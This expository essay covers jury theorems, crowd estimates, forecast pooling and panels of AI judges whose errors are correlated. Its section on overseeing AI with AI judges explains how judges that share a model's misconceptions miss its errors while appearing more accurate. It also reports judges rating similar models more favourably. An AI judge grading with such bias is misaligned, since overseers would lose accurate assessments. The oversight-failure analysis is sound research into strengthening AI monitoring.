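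Three jurors decide by majority rule, with guilt and innocence equally likely at the start. Each recognises guilt with probability 0.9 but innocence with probability only 0.6. A juror whose own evidence suggests guilt has odds of 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, that the defendant is guilty. This juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree. If those two vote as their own evidence suggests, they disagree with probability 0.18 when the defendant is guilty and 0.48 when the defendant is innocent, which multiplies the odds by 0.375. The odds of guilt are then 0.84 to 1, so the juror should vote to acquit. If each juror recognised guilt and innocence equally well, a split between the other two would carry no information, and it would be rational for jurors to vote as their own evidence suggests.

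Unanimity makes the problem much worse. A single vote then matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, and if eleven others are voting honestly, that is overwhelming evidence of guilt. A juror with doubts may reason that they must be mistaken. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, concluded that requiring unanimity may make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. If six jurors each have competence 0.7, then in equilibrium a juror whose evidence suggests innocence still votes to convict 65 per cent of the time. The six convict 19 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 14 per cent for a jury of three, and acquit 48 per cent of guilty ones. Overall they are right with probability 0.66, compared with 0.7 for one juror deciding alone.

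Andrew McLennan replied in 1998 that strategic voting need not threaten Condorcet's conclusion. If all jurors want the same thing, the combination of voting strategies that makes the group most likely to be right is an equilibrium. No juror can gain by departing from it, because any change that was better for one would be better for all, and the combination is already the best. It is also at least as accurate as honest voting. Under unanimity, for example, honest voting would make the six jurors right with probability only 0.56. The unanimity rule lowers their accuracy, and strategic voting recovers part of the loss. McLennan's argument doesn't show that real people will find the best equilibrium, and it doesn't apply if jurors disagree about how bad each kind of error is. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) defends the unanimity rule itself. If jurors can communicate or a trial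 can end without a verdict, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and in such an equilibrium unanimity outperforms every other rule.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested these predictions in the laboratory. Groups of three or six had to work out which of two jars they faced, and each member privately saw one ball, whose colour matched the jar with probability 0.7. The groups decided by majority or by unanimity, some after a straw poll. Under unanimity without a poll, theory predicts that people who draw the "innocent" colour will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. In the experiment, they did so a little over a third of the time in groups of three and a little under half in groups of six. So people do vote strategically, though less than predicted in the larger groups.

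That shortfall reduces wrongful convictions. If six jurors vote against their evidence 48 per cent of the time, they convict an innocent defendant in about 7 per cent of cases rather than the predicted 19. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. The experimenters made the evidence independent and told everyone how reliable it was, so the study tests how people vote when Condorcet's premises hold but does not measure how often they hold in a courtroom.

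### Galton's ox and the arithmetic of averages

Estimates of quantities are easier to study because someone can look up the answer. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published the results of a competition at an English agricultural fair, where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) reports that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of 0.75 per cent. The middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, so the typical guess was also within a few per cent of the true weight. This was a single case, in which an informed crowd judged a familiar animal.

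Part of the effect is arithmetic. Let the estimates be x₁ to xₙ, their mean m and the truth t. Write each error as (xᵢ − m) + (m − t), square it and average over the crowd. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of a crowd's mean estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. If three people guessed 1,100, 1,180 and 1,300 pounds for Galton's ox, their average squared error would be 6,777 and the variance of their guesses 6,756. The squared error of their mean would therefore be about 22, which puts the mean within five pounds of the true weight.

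The identity holds for any numbers, including foolish guesses, so a crowd's beating its average member is not evidence that its members are independent or competent. The identity also does not show that variety is good in itself, since a wild guess raises the average individual error as well as the variance. Averaging does not remove a mistake that everyone shares. If a thick coat made the ox look 100 pounds heavier to all three guessers, the variance would still be 6,756, but their mean would be 95 pounds too high. This is the numerical counterpart of the misleading case, and adding guessers with the same illusion would not help.

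### When people see each other's answers

Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested social influence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, factual questions on subjects such as Swiss population density and crime. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, some groups learned nothing about the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. In the groups that received this information, individual estimates converged and people grew more confident, but the collective estimate did not become more accurate.

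By the identity, if variance falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must also fall, so the students did learn something from one another. But an observer could infer less from their agreement, because a narrow range of answers no longer meant that the truth was likely to lie inside it.

Later experiments found that a group's accuracy depends on how its members communicate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) put people in networks where each saw the average answer of a few neighbours. If everyone had equally many neighbours, the group's mean became more accurate, because people with good estimates revised them less and so pulled the others' estimates toward their own. If one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved toward that person's answer, which could make it more or less accurate, much as in the opinion-leader model.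 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Group members could discard implausible answers and compare their reasons, and because the groups did not hear each other, their remaining errors could still partly cancel.

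This evidence does not settle whether juries or electorates should deliberate. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), a theoretical study of deliberating jurors, notes that discussion has also amplified biases and led groups away from the truth. Few people have a personal or partisan stake in a question like the height of a tower, so findings from such questions may not apply to trials or elections.

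### Do people notice correlated evidence?

Correlated evidence is more dangerous when people fail to discount it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people discount it. Their subjects estimated an unknown number from one source's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with a new one. If the first source gives 100 and the other three each give 0, each report is 50. Averaging the four visible numbers gives 62.5, but the four underlying signals average 25, because every report includes the first source's signal. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means treating the reports as independent, the median subject scored 0.68. Higher stakes barely changed this (0.65). In a simpler version of the task the median was 0.00, so people can make the correction when they see that it is needed.

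In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) asked whether groups do any better than individuals. According to Fehrler and colleagues' 2020 plan for the experiment, an urn is red or blue with equal probability, and three of its five balls are that colour. Individuals see three draws. In groups of three, each member sees one draw, may report it to the others, and then votes. One urn, say the red one, can mislead them because half the time all three draws from it come out blue.

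Three blue balls therefore appear with probability 0.216 if the urn is blue and 0.532 if it is red. After three blue balls, the urn is red with probability 0.71. After two blue balls and one red, it is blue with probability 0.75. The best strategy is to answer blue after one or two blue balls and red after none or three, which is right 68 per cent of the time. Choosing the majority colour is right 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

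Participants did poorly, and groups were about as inaccurate as individuals. The experiment was an extreme case, designed so that agreement misleads, and participants had read rules saying that the evidence might be rigged. People outside the laboratory get no such warning. The experiment shows that pooling misleading evidence does not by itself make people recognize that it is misleading, but it provides little information about how common such evidence is.

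### Combining forecasts

Forecasters give probabilities rather than votes, and the natural way to combine these, averaging, often gives a result too close to 50 per cent. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at 0.7. Each one's evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. If they have read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing and the combined probability remains 0.7. In most cases the right probability is somewhere in between, so statisticians often "extremise" an average by pushing it away from 50 per cent. A common method is to average the log odds and multiply the result by a factor greater than one. With two forecasters, a factor of 2 corresponds to independent evidence and 1 to identical evidence. A factor of 1.5 turns 0.7 into 0.78.

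Pushing the average forecast away from 50 per cent is right only if the forecasters started at 50 per cent. If an event has a base rate of 10 per cent and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 20, the combined probability is 36 per cent. Pushing the average of 20 per cent away from 50 would lower it when it should rise. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2022 that, under certain conditions on how forecasters' information overlaps, pushing the average away from the prior gives a better worst-case guarantee than is possible without knowing the prior.

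Tournaments test these methods on questions that later get definite answers. The best known is the geopolitical forecasting competition that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Using data from more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 events, Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that a log-odds average with one fitted extremising factor outperformed several standard methods. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, combined extremising with training, teamwork and extra weight for good forecasters. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Those margins reflect all these methods together, so they don't show how much extremising contributed. Tetlock and Gardner also say that extremising helped much less with teams of top forecasters,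 as the two-forecaster example would lead one to expect, because these teams already shared what they knew.

A fitted extremising factor reflects how much forecasters' information overlapped on past questions, which may differ from the overlap on the next one. Under the usual squared-error score, moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.845 improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 77 per cent of the time. If all the forecasters relied on the same bad report, extremising adds confidence to their shared mistake.

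## Evidence from panels of AI models

AI panels are useful for testing Condorcet's premises because researchers can add judges cheaply, give them thousands of questions with known answers, and see which mistakes they share.

Machine learning engineers used voting long before language models existed. They built ensembles by training many classifiers on one problem and combining the outputs. In 1994 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby explained why ensembles work, using the identity that relates a crowd's error to its variance. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a single language model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, a method they called self-consistency. Developers also began using language models to grade other models' outputs, because human graders are slow and expensive. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing the single AI judge with a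 panel of smaller, varied models, and reported that the panel did better than a single large judge.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent a panel of AI models is. Nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of models) read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models judged 1,000 pairs from each of two collections, MNLI and SNLI, and 1,000 items from a third, AlphaNLI, which asks for the more plausible of two explanations.

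On MNLI, the main collection, the average judge was right 67.5 per cent of the time, and the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of votes. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two responses to a user.

| Collection | Effective votes | Accuracy predicted if independent | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
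|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

To simulate the predicted results, Kohli first recorded how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, separately for items with little, moderate or much disagreement among the human annotators. The simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from these frequencies, independently of the other votes, 10,000 times per item. Simple arithmetic gives much the same answer for MNLI. Nine independent voters who are each right 67.5 per cent of the time give the right label an outright majority 87 per cent of the time. Because wrong votes are split between two labels, the right label gets the most votes about 94 per cent of the time.

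The real panel fell 22 points short because its members made errors on the same items. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9 per cent of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about one unanimous item in 5,000. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, about half the errors came from judges seeing a contradiction where people did not, which looks like a tendency the models share.

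Kohli attributes only 7 per cent of the shortfall to some items being harder than others, or 13.5 per cent with a finer grading of difficulty. But this grading is based on how much people disagree, so an item that is obvious to people but misleads models counts as easy. Such items could account for much of the rest of the shortfall.

Human annotators looked more independent. Samples of ten human labels per item were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three collections. The comparison favours people, however, because the correct answer was defined as the one most annotators gave. The human majority could therefore never be wrong, and any joint disagreement with it by the models counted as a shared error, even if their answer was better supported. The low figure for the models does not depend on this definition. The nine model judges were worth 2.7 votes on the 179 items where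 at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key.

The panel can still be useful. On MNLI, it beat its average member by 4.5 points, and nobody can identify the best member without already knowing some of the correct answers.

### Larger panels and better judges

Five of Kohli's judges were together worth 1.96 votes, so the other four added little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same three collections, but it was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. Small models also gain little from voting. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) showed judges a reference answer and asked whether a student model's solution was correct. The best judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and three-model juries drawn from the top five added 0.06 of a percentage point. When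 the models debated before voting, accuracy fell in every configuration tested.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But when both models were wrong, accurate models also agreed more often than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for a shared developer.

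Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three highly capable models from different companies, on 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Five much smaller models had a correlation of 0.20 and were equivalent to 2.8. Yet the majority vote of the three strong models was right on 93.3 per cent of pairs, compared with only 70.5 per cent for the five weaker ones. A panel can be equivalent to more independent votes simply because its members make different mistakes.

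The three strong models averaged 71 per cent accuracy on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, but their majority vote scored 68 per cent. Voting can lower accuracy like this only if most of the panel gets many of the same cases wrong.

The correlation between judges' errors may also depend on the true answer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models approving or rejecting factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. To see why this dependence matters, suppose five judges each approve a sound program independently with probability 0.8, but all five approve a faulty program a quarter of the time and all reject it otherwise. Unanimous approval then has probability 0.33 for a sound program and 0.25 for a faulty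 one, so it is weak evidence that the program is sound. Exactly four approvals would prove that it is sound, since the judges never disagree about a faulty program.

In the actual votes the difference was small on average. Like the simulations of 14 advisers, Li and Hai's model gives each judge a partly shared hidden score. For openly downloadable models from different families, they estimate a correlation between scores of about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. Individual pairs of models differed more. In a large panel only the shared part of the score matters, so the error rate approaches

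Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is competence, ρ is the correlation between scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of judges would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one judge.

### Where voting helps

Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used voting to decide whether 1,761 speakers in recordings of council meetings were officials or members of the public. Three classifiers scored 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 per cent, and their majority vote scored 87.7. The gain over the best classifier could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but the gains over the other two were clear. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different context, such as fixed examples or the neighbouring speakers. A majority vote of three independent classifiers with the same average accuracy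 would have scored about 94 per cent, so the actual gain over that average was roughly a quarter of what independent classifiers would have achieved.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports larger gains from a panel whose members solve each problem themselves instead of grading solutions. One model produced twelve candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Choosing the model's most common answer solved 11 problems. Choosing the candidate that agreed with a panel of different models solved 17, which were all the problems that had a correct candidate. On 674 olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent, which could be due to chance.

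Low correlation does not explain these gains, because Liu's models had an average error correlation of 0.47, higher than the 0.39 in Kohli's panel. A more important difference is that a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. In Liu's model of shared difficulty, four solvers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.47, all fail on about 11 per cent of problems, compared with 0.8 per cent if they were independent. But if each failing solver chooses the most tempting wrong answer half the time, all four agree on that answer in only 0.7 per cent of problems. If a question had just two possible answers, all four would give the same wrong answer on the full 11 per cent.

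This fits Liu's findings on unanimous panels. These panels were right 99.5 per cent of the time on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and 76.9 per cent of the time on the science questions. The science score was lower partly because the models shared conventions, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's default unit when the question required another.

The two groups of studies also use different baselines. Liu mainly compares panels with one model sampled repeatedly, which mostly gives the same answer, whereas Kohli compares them with their best member. Liu concedes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. Among judges of more similar strength, two or three effective votes can be enough to do so. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only 2.6 effective votes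 but still outperformed every member.

### Pooled AI forecasts

Panels have another advantage in forecasting, because an average can use small differences that a vote would discard. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions from a live tournament. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

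Choosing which models to pool matters more than drawing more forecasts from the best one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast 113 events and scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts, with at most three from any model. The best team used four models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate alone, but excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

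Pooling did less well in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared predicted rankings of new ventures with actual outcomes. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. Combining it with another strong model raised the correlation to 0.77, an insignificant gain, and a pool of all 20 models did worse than the best one alone. The models differed widely in skill, and weaker models reduce the accuracy of a pool that weights all its members equally.

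### When advisers visibly disagree

People who consult several AI advisers see the votes but not the right answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* examines how often they would see a split, defined as at least two advisers on each side, even if the advisers were independent. With 20 advisers, each right with probability 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time. But the user sees a split about 61 per cent of the time, because the chance that at most one adviser errs is only 0.39 and the chance that nineteen or more err is negligible.

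As such a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. With n advisers of competence p, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ and the chance of near-unanimity roughly as pⁿ. The two rates are equal when 4(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.8. Below that competence, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough, which happens at 14 advisers when p = 0.7 and at 6 when p = 0.6.

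A split vote does not show that a panel has failed, but a narrow one should lower a user's confidence. If 14 independent advisers are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.94 before the vote is known, but 0.84 after an 8 to 6 vote. Advisers whose errors are correlated can agree more often than independent advisers would. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 32 per cent of items, whereas independent judges with the same average competence would be unanimous on about 3 per cent.

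### Overseeing AI with AI judges

As AI systems produce more work than people can check, developers increasingly rely on other AI systems to check it. Using many judges should help because one can catch a mistake that another misses. Whether it does depends on two correlations, one among the judges and one between the judges and the model they are checking.

Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of questions wrongly, and each judge correctly assesses 90 per cent of the model's answers. If the judges always give the same verdict, but their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the panel catches 90 per cent of the model's errors, just as a single judge would, and extra judges cost money without making it more or less accurate.

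Now suppose the judges share some of the model's misconceptions. Each recognises only 40 per cent of the model's wrong answers but 95.6 per cent of its right ones, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. If the judges are otherwise independent, a majority vote of three judges catches 35 per cent of the errors and a majority vote of eleven catches 25 per cent. The panel's overall accuracy meanwhile rises from 90 per cent with one judge to 92.5 per cent with eleven, so someone who looked only at accuracy would think that oversight had improved.

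There is good evidence that judges share mistakes with the models they grade. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured how similar two models were by how much their answers agreed beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracies, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and Llama scored 51 per cent.

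Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This overrated less accurate models, whose wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the key, and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers counted as wrong when the key was wrong.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If that continues, judges will share more errors with the models they check just as people become less able to notice them. Later results from Hossain and colleagues partly support this worry. On RewardBench, strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a strong model and a weak one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, three Gemini models had almost the same error correlation as far weaker models, so greater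 capability doesn't always increase the correlation.

Nobody has established why capable models' errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause, a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and found that training judges with it slightly reduced the correlation. Most of the evidence also comes from benchmark questions. Checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding it, and a judge that can run a program's tests won't necessarily repeat the programmer's mistake. But a panel that only reads and votes gives weak protection against errors common to current models, and training on its verdicts would reward the errors it misses.

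### Remedies

The most common remedy for correlated errors is to choose models from different developers, or families, but the benefit varies. In *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.05, the three most similar pairs were all from different families, and keeping just the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Measured errors are a better guide than the developer's name. Li and colleagues took panels of the most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate but less redundant ones, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Mixing strong and weak models can also make a panel less accurate than its strongest members. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the effective votes doubled to 3.8, but on RewardBench the majority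 scored 91.5 per cent, while the three strongest judges alone scored 93.3.

Rewording the question barely changes the number of effective votes. When Kohli tried new wording, a different order of labels and more randomness in the answers, the number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Sampling one model repeatedly also adds little, since Li and Hai found that a model's repeated votes were nearly copies of one another. Giving judges different information is more promising. The council-meeting classifiers gained from receiving different context, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that giving each forecaster a different part of the information prevents herding.

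Optimal weights assume independent errors, so they cannot remove a mistake that the whole panel shares. Weighting Kohli's judges by accuracy raised the MNLI score by 0.2 points. On any collection, no stable method closed more than about 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. Li and Hai gained more by changing the number of votes needed for approval, which reduced the loss from errors by 16 per cent compared with majority rule. About four fifths of that reduction came from accounting for which mistakes were more serious, and the rest from modelling the correlation between errors.

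People can help even when they are less accurate than the models, if they are right on cases where the models make the same mistakes. Averaging their judgments with the models' may lose this advantage. In the venture tournament, combining the best human with the best model lowered the correlation with the outcome from 0.74 to 0.67. People's time may be better spent carefully checking a small set of cases. Hossain and colleagues use such a set to find which errors the judges share and to choose a voting rule. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and judged model against known answers.
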